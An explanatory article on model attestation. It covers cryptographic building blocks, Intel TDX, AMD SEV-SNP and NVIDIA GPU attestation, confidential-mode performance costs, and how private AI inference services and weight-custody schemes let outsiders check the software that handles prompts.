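# Model attestation: verifiable evidence about an AI system's hardware, internal state and supply chain

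## What an attestation is and who has to trust whom

Model attestation means producing signed or mathematically checkable records about an AI system's hardware, software, weights (the learned numbers that make one model differ from another), internal condition while it runs, and origin. An attestation is a signed statement about the state of a machine, model or process that another party can check. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers have worked for more than twenty years on ways for one computer to decide whether to trust another.

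A hosted model runs on the computers of the company that offers it (the provider). A customer who sends it a prompt gets back only text. The text does not show which weights produced it, so the provider could have served a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertised, a practice called model substitution. The text also does not show what machine ran the model, whether the model was in the same condition as when the provider tested it, or where the weights came from and who altered them.

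*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a comic example. A user asks a chatbot which medical condition turns a shadow the wrong color. The chatbot diagnoses "umbrachromotosis", possibly fatal within 7 to 14 days, and offers a cure for a deposit of 0.24 ether, a cryptocurrency. The model may have malfunctioned, or a thief may have broken in. The user has no assurance that Output = Program(Input), where the program is the properly deployed model and the input is the user's own prompt. Most substitutions would be far harder to notice, since a cheaper model's answer looks like any other.

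### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte value. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so 32 bytes are enough to identify a file of any size. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes, and changing any one of them changes the hash. In attestation, such a hash is called a measurement.

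A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, who publishes a matching public key. If a provider signs the sentence "model A has the hash 2cf24dba…", anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the sentence has changed. Allen and colleagues point out that TLS, the protocol behind ordinary secure web connections, protects data with a key that both ends share and does not sign it. A customer who saves an answer therefore cannot prove to a court or a regulator that it came from the provider, because the customer could have forged it.

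A valid signature may come from an old reply. To rule that out, the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh random number such as 7f3a09…, which must be part of the signed data in the reply. A recording of last month's reply would contain the wrong number.

A nonce shows when an attestation was signed, but not when the measurement was taken. If a server hashes its weights only at startup and then runs for four weeks, it can answer today's nonce within seconds using a four-week-old hash.

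A commitment lets a provider fix data in advance without revealing it. To commit to a "yes" or "no" answer, the provider hashes the answer together with a long random number and publishes the result. If it hashed the answer alone, anyone could hash both "yes" and "no" and see which matched. Later the provider reveals the answer and the number so that everyone can repeat the calculation. A plain hash is usually enough to hide secret weights, since nobody can guess billions of numbers. Allen and colleagues describe how a provider can publish a commitment to its weights and then prove, with more advanced mathematics, that a given answer came from them without showing them to the customer.

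A Merkle tree extends the hash to long lists. For a list of eight entries, A to H, the provider hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value remains, the root. To show that C is on the list, the provider hands over C and three sibling hashes: those for D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get the hash for CD, combines that with AB's to get the hash for ABCD, and combines that with EFGH's to get a root, which must match the published one. Each doubling of the list adds one sibling hash, so proving that an entry is in a list of a million takes about 20 of them, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

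*Composable Attestation* (Sun and Evans, 2026) applies the structure to a language-model system, with separate entries for the execution environment, the hardware's security status, the weights and the software libraries. When one library changes, the operator does not have to measure everything else again. The paper's algorithm pairs a leftover entry with itself, so a list of three entries and the same list with its last entry repeated produce the same root. A careful design would also fix the number of entries to prevent this.

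### Five roles and one exchange

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the common vocabulary for attestation between computers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023, and engineers usually call it RFC 9334. It is informational, so it defines roles and the messages between them but does not prescribe a particular protocol.

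| Role | What it does | For a hosted model, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Measures itself and signs the evidence | The server that runs the model |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip manufacturer |
| Supplier of reference values | Publishes the known-good measurements | The provider, or an auditor who has examined the software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and issues a result | An audit body, or the customer's own software |
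| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer or a regulator |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) illustrates the roles with a design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the approved hashes of the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. It places the manifest in a transparency log, a public record that makes later tampering detectable.

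Before scoring begins, a verifier outside the agency, such as an audit authority, supplies a nonce. The agency's server runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the components as they load and chains the hashes into one measurement. It then signs the measurement, the nonce and a timestamp with a key that the chip manufacturer has certified. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the manifest. An applicant who doubts a score can rely on the verifier's result without seeing the weights.

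The applicant trusts the verifier, and the verifier trusts the chip manufacturer to have built the isolation properly and certified only genuine keys. Nobody has to trust the agency to run what it promised, which is the purpose of attestation. But the agency wrote the manifest, so every check will pass even if the approved rubric is unfair. The log is evidence only that the agency did not swap the rubric afterwards.

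RFC 9334 allows one organization to hold several roles. A provider may own the server, publish the reference values and operate the verifier. The customer then gets a signed result whose worth depends mostly on the provider's honesty, which was already in doubt. An outside verifier helps, but if it has only a hash from the provider, it can confirm little more than whether the software has changed.

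Trust can also run in the opposite direction. In the document's machine-learning example, a manufacturer sells devices that contain a secret model and worries that customers will copy it. The manufacturer's server is the relying party, and it releases the model or its decryption key only after the device passes attestation.

An attestation result can reach relying parties in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and can show it to any number of relying parties. This would be convenient for a provider with millions of customers, but the result ages, and each customer has to decide how old a result to accept. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier. This lets the customer choose who checks the evidence, but it exposes more about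 the provider's machines.

Evidence is separate from the verdict on it. Tsyrulnikov (2026) makes this explicit in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft format for signed records that accompany individual AI answers. The attester signs the receipt, but someone else still has to appraise it.

### Exact configurations and properties

The agency's verifier looks for an exact match, which is simple to check. But Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) that this approach would cause problems on personal computers. In theory, a verifier would have to judge every operating system at every patch level. In practice, it would accept a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. Each security update would change the hash. The report would also give any observer an exact inventory of the machine, making an attack easier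 to plan.

They proposed attesting properties instead. A property is an aspect of how the machine behaves, such as keeping its programs strictly separate, and machines with quite different software can share it. They conceded that no component could reliably determine such properties from a configuration by itself. As a practical solution, they suggested that a trusted third party evaluate configurations and certify which of them have the property.

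The argument is at least as strong for AI, because a regulator may care a great deal about what is in a training set but rarely about its hash. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) defines property attestation for this setting. In its example, a model trainer proves that the share of training records with a certain attribute, such as being female, meets a required value.

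A verifier can link a hash to a property in two ways. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the older one, in which a trusted authority supplies the measurements that correspond to the property and the verifier checks whether the signed measurement is among them. The newer way is to test for the property inside protected hardware and sign the result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) writes every attestation of this kind in one form. A program takes inputs *i* and computes *o* = *f*(*i*), the hardware signs a statement about *i* and *o*, and an assertion *P*(*i*, *o*) states what the verifier may conclude. For example, if the inputs are a model and a test set and the program is an accuracy test, the assertion might be that the model with hash X scored 91% on the test set with hash Y.

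*KNOX* (2026), a design for enforcing rules on generative models, uses the same form for a policy rather than a score. The signature binds the policy that governs a run to the user's prompt and the applicable regulations, so nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later.

The reliability of a list of approved measurements depends on the judgment of the authority that approved them. To rely on a signed test result, the verifier, or someone it trusts, has to have read the test program and know what it does, because the result is only as reliable as that program.

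### Three layers, three questions

Attestation records cover three layers of an AI system. Hardware attestation covers the machine and the software loaded on it. Model-state attestation covers numbers that describe the model's internal behavior as it runs, such as how far its outputs have drifted from a baseline. Supply-chain attestation covers the data, code and earlier models from which the weights came. *The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026), a self-published draft specification tied to its author's own patent family, would bind all three into a single record. All three are useful because a sound machine can still run a poisoned model, and careful documentation of a model doesn't show whether the machine running it has been compromised.

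Three questions apply to a record at any layer: is it authentic, does it measure what it is claimed to measure, and does what it measures matter for the decision?

Signatures, certificates and nonces are good evidence that a record is authentic as long as the keys stay secret, but they do not show that the result it contains is a fair measurement. For example, a signed record that a model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a safety test could be authentic even if the test was poorly designed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of shared technical formats for AI governance, concedes that signed hashes protect a value from alteration after signing but cannot show that the test set was representative or free of manipulation. It proposes that independent auditors rerun the evaluation on the same hashed data. A rerun would expose an invented score, but it would expose a test set full of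 easy requests only if the auditors also read the requests.

Whether the number matters is a question about AI rather than cryptography, because a model can refuse every request in the test and still comply with one that nobody thought to include. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that using a hash to establish exactly which model answered does not show that the model deserves trust. Even Fields, who would make attestation compulsory for high-stakes systems, says it does not guarantee safe behavior and compares the scheme to a financial audit, which certifies a company's processes but not its future solvency.

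The usual documentation for AI models can be wrong from the moment it is written. A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, training and test results. The provider writes it, and, as Duddu and colleagues observe, the reader has to take the provider's word for the contents. Inventories of a model's components have a similar problem. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on generating such inventories securely, identifies the risk that the documented information will not match the model's actual properties. Logs have the same problem if the provider alone decides what goes into them. Signing a log or copying it to a blockchain prevents later edits but does not correct entries that were false when they were written.

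Fields calls model cards, training logs and static benchmarks "fundamentally non-verifiable". This is close to true for a model behind a provider's interface, but it goes too far for models with public weights, where anyone with enough computing power can repeat a published test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, offers partial verification. A provider can submit its model, and the company computes certain metrics and signs the resulting card. Duddu and colleagues note that this service covers only the metrics the certifier can compute, and that it cannot verify claims about a training set too sensitive to hand over or show that a particular answer came from a particular model.

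## How processors and GPUs report what they are running

The owner of a server can replace almost any software on it, including any program that reports what else is running. Hardware attestation therefore starts from a secret that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that no software should be able to read. The chip derives signing keys from the secret, and the manufacturer issues certificates for the matching public keys.

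Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server, can normally read and change everything in their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both can produce a signed report, which engineers call a quote, of the software the virtual machine started with.

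### From startup to a signed quote on Intel TDX

A computer starts in stages. Firmware runs first and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which then starts the applications. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and adds the hash to a protected register. A malicious kernel cannot remove its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the kernel ran. Secure boot is a separate safeguard that blocks software without an approved signature.

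TDX has five such registers of 48 bytes each for every virtual machine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) gives their usual contents:

| Register | What it covers | Can software add to it after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware | No |
| RTMR0 | The firmware's data and settings | Yes |
| RTMR1 | The kernel, its startup files and boot parameters | Yes |
| RTMR2 | Applications of the operating system | Yes |
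| RTMR3 | Nothing by default | Yes |

MRTD is the launch measurement. The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, computes it as the hypervisor loads the first pages of memory, hashing them in 256-byte blocks along with each block's address. Once the hypervisor finalizes the launch, nobody can add to MRTD.

The other four registers start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine can only extend them:

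new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new hash)

The sign ‖ joins two strings of bytes, and SHA-384 is a hash function like SHA-256 with a longer output. If the firmware records item A and then item B, the register's value depends on both items and their order. Software that runs later can add item C, but it cannot return the register to a value that leaves out B.

When a verifier asks for evidence, software inside the virtual machine chooses 64 bytes of data, such as the verifier's nonce, and passes them to the TDX module. The processor combines them with the five measurements and its firmware version numbers, and protects the result with a message authentication code, a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The key never leaves the processor, so only software on the same machine can check this report.

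To make the report useful to outsiders, the virtual machine passes it to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs in its own isolated region of memory. The quoting enclave has the processor check the code, then signs the report with an attestation key to produce the quote. Another Intel program on the machine has already certified the attestation key with a key derived from the hardware. Intel issued a certificate for this hardware-derived key when the owner registered the machine. A verifier can therefore follow the signatures from Intel's root certificate to the hardware-derived key, then to the attestation key, and then to the quote.

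Intel's certificates show that a genuine Intel machine produced the quote. Customers still have to check the quote's contents against their own security policy, as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) points out.

### How AMD SEV-SNP differs

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a small separate processor on AMD's chips that measures the virtual machine and signs the report itself, so AMD needs no quoting enclave. The signing key depends on the chip's built-in secret and its firmware version, so a machine with outdated firmware cannot sign as if it had the update. However, researchers have extracted the built-in secret from one older generation of chips.

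The certificates run from AMD's root key to a key for the processor family and then to the key of the individual chip. Some cloud companies do not want customers to know which chip they are using, so AMD lets these companies sign with a different key, which shows that the chip is genuine without identifying it.

*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild attested software, contrasts TDX's five registers with the single measurement in an AMD report. AMD's chip builds this measurement page by page, hashing each page's contents, address, type and access permissions together with the previous result. The measurement typically covers the firmware, kernel, startup files, kernel settings and the processor's initial state. The measured kernel can cover the rest of the disk by checking each block against a measured hash.

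AMD also offers a check before launch. The owner of a virtual machine signs its expected measurement, and the chip will not run the machine if the measurement does not match. Without this check, the owner would learn only from its report that the virtual machine had been modified, after it had started running.

### The GPU's own report

Large models do most of their calculation on graphics processing units (GPUs), which the processor's memory encryption does not cover. Data travels between the processor and GPU over a connection called PCIe, where the server's owner could read or alter it. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This mode works only with a confidential virtual machine.

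NVIDIA has published few technical details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced the design together from patents, the open parts of the driver (the software a computer uses to control its GPU) and traffic they intercepted on an H100. Their account is the most complete available, but parts of it are inferred.

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique identity key. As the GPU starts, a series of small processors on it check NVIDIA's signatures on one another's firmware. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of that firmware, and signs the attestation key's certificate with the identity key. It uses the attestation key to sign a report with 64 records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration.

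A verifier inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then asks NVIDIA's server whether any certificate has been revoked, checks the report's signature, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

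The driver and the GPU also agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside its protected memory.

A firewall on the GPU blocks the server's owner from accessing that memory and most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire register space. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. In confidential mode, 1,042 fields were still readable, and NVIDIA has not documented their purpose.

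The main change in the Blackwell generation, for models that need several GPUs, is that it can encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Hopper's confidential mode at first allowed one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA later let a virtual machine use eight, but left NVLink unencrypted to preserve speed. NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 listed only single-GPU use on Blackwell, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models with driver 595 across eight B200 GPUs with the connections encrypted.

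Engineers also expected Blackwell to eliminate the staging buffer by letting the GPU access the virtual machine's private memory directly. Asad and Grunseid's server still needed the buffer because the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection in a rack.

### Binding the GPU to the processor

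By default, the processor's quote contains no measurement of the GPU, and the GPU's report contains no measurement of the virtual machine. If a customer checks the quote and the report separately, a dishonest provider can send a genuine quote from one server and a genuine GPU report from another, while running the model on an unprotected GPU. Using the same nonce for both does not prevent this, because the provider can forward it to both servers.

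The software in the virtual machine can link the GPU's report to the processor's quote through the 64 bytes of the quote that it can fill. It writes a manifest that includes a hash of the GPU's report, then puts a hash of the manifest into those bytes. The processor signs the quote, so any later change to the GPU report can be detected. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, similarly includes GPU evidence in one combined report per server, with the processor as the anchor of trust.

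The signature still shows only that software in the virtual machine supplied a particular hash. The customer has to know from the reference values that this software checks the same GPU it sends data to and stops if the check fails.

Even with the reports bound together, no single certificate covers both chips. Intel and NVIDIA can each vouch only for their own firmware, and each has its own root certificate, revocation service and reference values. Either company can withdraw its approval of a version while the other's approval stays valid.

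According to Intel (2026), its Trust Authority service verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and includes NVIDIA's signed response in its own. Intel's service returns an error if NVIDIA's is down, and the nonce may expire if NVIDIA's is slow. Intel can run the GPU check locally, but the local software still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are working on a common format for the combined result. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) state in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud, that customers should release secrets only if every component passes and all of them belong together. An optional field, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown", records whether the components are provably bound together. A customer who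 follows the rule strictly would have to treat "unknown" as a failure.

The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the attestation and that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. A model too large for one GPU needs this kind of sharing, so the draft's trust model does not yet fit the largest AI systems.

### One verification from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model running in a virtual machine on a TDX server with one NVIDIA GPU. The hospital's software acts as the verifier. The virtual machine has created a key pair for the encrypted connection to the hospital.

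1. The hospital sends a nonce.
2. The virtual machine obtains the GPU's report and writes a manifest containing the nonce, a hash of the report and a hash of its public connection key. It puts the manifest's hash into a quote and returns everything with the certificates.
3. The hospital follows Intel's certificates from its own stored copy of the root to the quoting enclave's key and checks for revocations. This rules out software that imitates a TDX processor, as well as machines whose keys Intel has revoked.
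4. It checks the signature on the quote, which rules out later changes to the contents.
5. It checks the version numbers of the processor's firmware and the TDX module, and confirms that debug mode is off. This rules out versions with known flaws and a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor can read.
6. It compares MRTD and the RTMRs with its reference values, which rules out a different firmware or kernel and any unapproved application that the system measured.
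7. It hashes the manifest, compares the result with the 64 bytes in the quote, and checks each item in the manifest. This rules out a replayed quote, a GPU report from elsewhere that the approved software never accepted, and a connection that ends outside the attested virtual machine.
8. It checks NVIDIA's certificates, their revocation status and the signature on the GPU's report. This rules out a counterfeit GPU and an altered report.
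9. It compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and confirms that debugging is off, which rules out modified firmware and a GPU that someone has opened for inspection.
10. If any check fails or a required service does not answer, the hospital rejects the server. Otherwise it sends the records over the connection whose key it has just checked.

### Weights that load after launch

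A quote covers the software that the virtual machine launched. It doesn't cover weights that load later unless someone measures them. Without that measurement, all of the hospital's checks could succeed even if the provider had put a smaller model on the disk.

Weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so they usually sit on a separate disk or arrive over the network once the system is running. Asad and colleagues state that AMD's launch measurement leaves out files from disks that the system mounts later, downloaded code and any changes while the machine runs. The GPU's report does not cover these either, because its records describe the GPU itself, so neither report would reveal that an attacker had broken into the virtual machine after launch.

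On TDX, the software that loads the weights could hash them first and add the hash to RTMR3. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a system that already uses this register to record the settings and public key of its own attestation software. On AMD, the software could put the hash into the manifest. In both cases the customer relies on the program that computes the hash, so that program must also be measured.

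*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) extends the chain from the operating system to the application. It adds a kernel module that hashes the AI application as it runs and signs the result. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash matches the customer's policy. This addresses a weakness of ordinary setups, in which a cluster administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data.

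### What confidential mode costs

Calculation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between chips, so it depends on how often a workload has to wait for that traffic. The throughput losses below range from under 1% to 63%.

In an early benchmark, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead of confidential mode at below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters on a Hopper GPU. Newer measurements have replaced it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared normal and confidential mode on a cloud server with one H100. At 10 requests per second, Mistral-7B's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (pieces of words) per second in confidential mode. At 5 requests per second, the output of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 994 to 820.

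The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential throughput. As shares of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The average wait for the first token also rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen. In a separate test with rising load, Qwen reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. A provider that plans its capacity from a lightly loaded server could therefore buy too few GPUs.

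Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, found much smaller losses on Blackwell when they tuned the system. They ran each workload with and without confidential mode on the same server, disks and GPUs.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of confidential mode | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% of throughput | The GPU waits while each new token travels to the processor |
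| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified software | Mostly around 1% or less, at worst 6.5% | Extra traffic with long prompts and answers |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% | NVLink encryption |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% | NVLink encryption |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% | NVLink encryption while the GPUs read the prompt |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit or tuned setup | Steps take 11–13% longer | NVLink encryption |

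Software caused most of the 34–39% loss. Serving software normally copies each new token to the processor while the GPU starts work on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang, a popular serving program, had to finish the copy first, which left the GPU idle. Moving the copying to a separate worker let the two steps overlap again.

Sending commands to the GPU was also slower, at 15.7 microseconds each instead of 3.45. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long when the processor sent them one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them. Neither fix helps with NVLink, where encryption slowed joint operations between GPUs by about 10%. This slowdown matters less with longer answers, because most of the time-consuming exchange between GPUs happens while they process the prompt.

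Chip generation alone cannot explain why the H100 lost 15.0–17.5% and the tuned B200 servers only 1.5–3%, since a single B200 lost anywhere from almost nothing to 39%. Standard serving software may account for much of the H100's loss, but Wang and colleagues did not trace where the time went. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with the tuned Blackwell results, but a customer who installs standard software may get less.

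The overhead is greatest for short requests in small batches. Schambach and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens. Throughput overhead was 63% with one request at a time and 35% with batches of 64. Larger batches reduce the overhead because the GPU has more to calculate between transfers.

Schambach and colleagues attested a virtual machine and GPU together in 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs. They ran the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays and skipped some checks because their hardware was a pre-production version, so a full check over the internet would probably take longer. A customer can attest a server once and then send many requests over the same connection without repeating the delay.

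## How private AI services let outsiders check their software

In the earlier hospital example, the approved software could copy every patient record to a log even if every measurement matches. To rule this out, someone has to connect the hash to source code and read that code.

### From a hash to readable code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the server runs and the processor measures. A provider could publish harmless source code and run a different binary, so publishing the code doesn't prove what the server is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for AI services that run in TEEs, describes three ways to link a binary to its source code.

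The most thorough way to let outsiders check the software is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file no matter who runs it. One party publishes the binary, and others rebuild it from the source and compare the two. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a timestamp that the compiler inserts. After compiling, the builder packs the program and its libraries into a container, then packs the container into the image that the trusted execution environment (TEE) measures. Every step has to be reproducible before an outsider can calculate the expected measurement without relying on the provider.

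If a build isn't reproducible, experts can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source. The provider can also use a binary that an independent organization has built and examined, but customers then have to trust that organization. Attackers can also compromise the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which developers' tools for building protected programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have added malware to them.

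A provider can let outsiders check its software without publishing its weights. In the guide's design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that decrypts the weights and prompts, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. The loader contains no secrets of its own, so outsiders can study how it handles their prompts without seeing the weights.

Some companies publish complete software images but only part of the source code. Researchers can still hash an image, run it and take it apart, although this is harder than reading source code.

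A provider could also show researchers a clean version and send one customer's requests to a modified one. A public log of every released version makes this hard to hide. If customers' devices refuse any server whose measurement is missing from the log, the provider has to log the modified version, where researchers can find it. The log does not prevent a bad release, and it helps only if someone examines the entries.

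### Audits and proofs

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell AI services that run in TEEs, and volunteers have examined much of their software. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) found only one professional audit of the software these companies use, a 2025 review of a shared component. He also describes two serious flaws that the volunteers missed.

The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July 2026. Its reviewers noted in August that the controls of SGLang, the serving program, required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those controls. In November an attacker exploited a flaw in the proxy and reached a control that could run incoming data as code. The reviewers had missed both the proxy flaw and the control's ability to run code. According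 to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests on one server on November 8, including some in confidential mode. The TEE had worked as intended, but the approved software was flawed.

At Venice, the key used to encrypt an answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it each time. An insider could substitute a different key and read the answers. Nobody noticed this in four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, before another researcher reported it.

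Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property in every execution the proof covers, whereas an auditor can check only the cases they think of. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) presents two systems that combine such proofs with attestation. The attestation identifies the software, and the proof establishes what that software can do with a prompt.

One of them, Verity, runs a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer goes back through the same customer's encrypted channel. This rules out leaks through the memory where a language model keeps intermediate results while it writes. If a server reuses that memory carelessly, data from Alice's medical question could affect Bob's answer even without an ordinary memory error.

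The other system, Bastion, uses llama2.c, a compact program for running Llama 2 models. Kang and his collaborators proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights that fit the supported 7-billion-parameter layout, so a checker doesn't need to see the weights. Both proofs depend on stated assumptions, and both programs are far simpler than the serving software that large providers use.

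### Four services compared

Apple in 2024 and Meta in 2025 committed to publishing enough for outsiders to check the software on their servers. Google has published less, and Anthropic has described a design but has not released a service.

| Service | What the company publishes | Who can inspect it | Who checks the server before it gets the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Every production software image, a log of measurements, and the source code of some security-critical parts | Anyone, with tools for running the software on a Mac | The user's device, which looks for the measurement in the log | In use since 2024 |
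| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Software hashes in a log that a third party keeps, images for researchers, and some source code | Anyone can read the log, and researchers can study the images | The WhatsApp app, which compares the attestation with the log | In use since 2025 |
| Google's Private AI Compute | A technical description | Reviewers whom Google engages | The user's device, which verifies the server's attestation | In use since November 2025 |
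| Anthropic's confidential inference | Design principles and a sketch of its own system | Anyone can assess the design, but there is no released software to inspect | Anthropic's keyserver | Research |

Apple's and Meta's devices check servers against a list that researchers can also read, which makes it risky for either company to run a secret version of its software. Both services also tie the attestation to the encryption keys, so an attacker who only relays a genuine server's attestation from another machine cannot read the data.

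*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that presents an open alternative, argues that Google's privacy claims are hard to verify because the software is closed and Google offers no binary for inspection. A user's device can confirm that the server runs software Google approved, but outsiders cannot find out what that software does. Google Cloud gives business customers more control by offering a developer kit that lets their own applications verify a server before sending it encrypted prompts.

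Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small loader on a separate virtual machine. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. Hardware measures the startup, and a keyserver releases decryption keys if the measurement is correct. Anthropic considers the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips immature, so it relies on its cloud suppliers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor.

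Anthropic's design protects data from many attackers, but it gives customers little to check. A separate Anthropic server decrypts each prompt and encrypts it again before the loader receives it, and Anthropic's keyserver determines which machines are trusted. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers, but that it is too early to predict what features might follow.

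In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced another route to zero data retention, in which the data needed to detect misuse stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. In October, LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) reported that Anthropic would absorb the technology and staff of Opaque, a confidential computing company. Miller notes that OpenAI is testing private inference too. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* puts the chance that both companies will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%.

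### Unlocking weights only for approved software

Attestation can also protect a model from the customers who run it. In an example from RFC 9334, a manufacturer releases a decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. Engineers call this attestation-gated key release. The same method can protect a user's data from a provider.

Opaque published an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Imran Siddique, an executive at Opaque, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The exchange works as follows:

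1. The model's builder encrypts the weights. The builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign a manifest that identifies the weights, the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence required.
2. The customer copies the encrypted weights to its server and starts the serving software in a TEE.
3. The software asks the key service for a nonce that works only once.
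4. The software creates a temporary key pair. It obtains signed evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the manifest requires it, that ties the nonce and the measurement to the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks the certificates, signatures, revocations and nonce. It then looks for the measurement in its own stored copy of the manifest, since an attacker could write and sign a different one.
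6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Someone who had only forwarded another machine's evidence could not decrypt it.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE. It has to renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving and erase the key.

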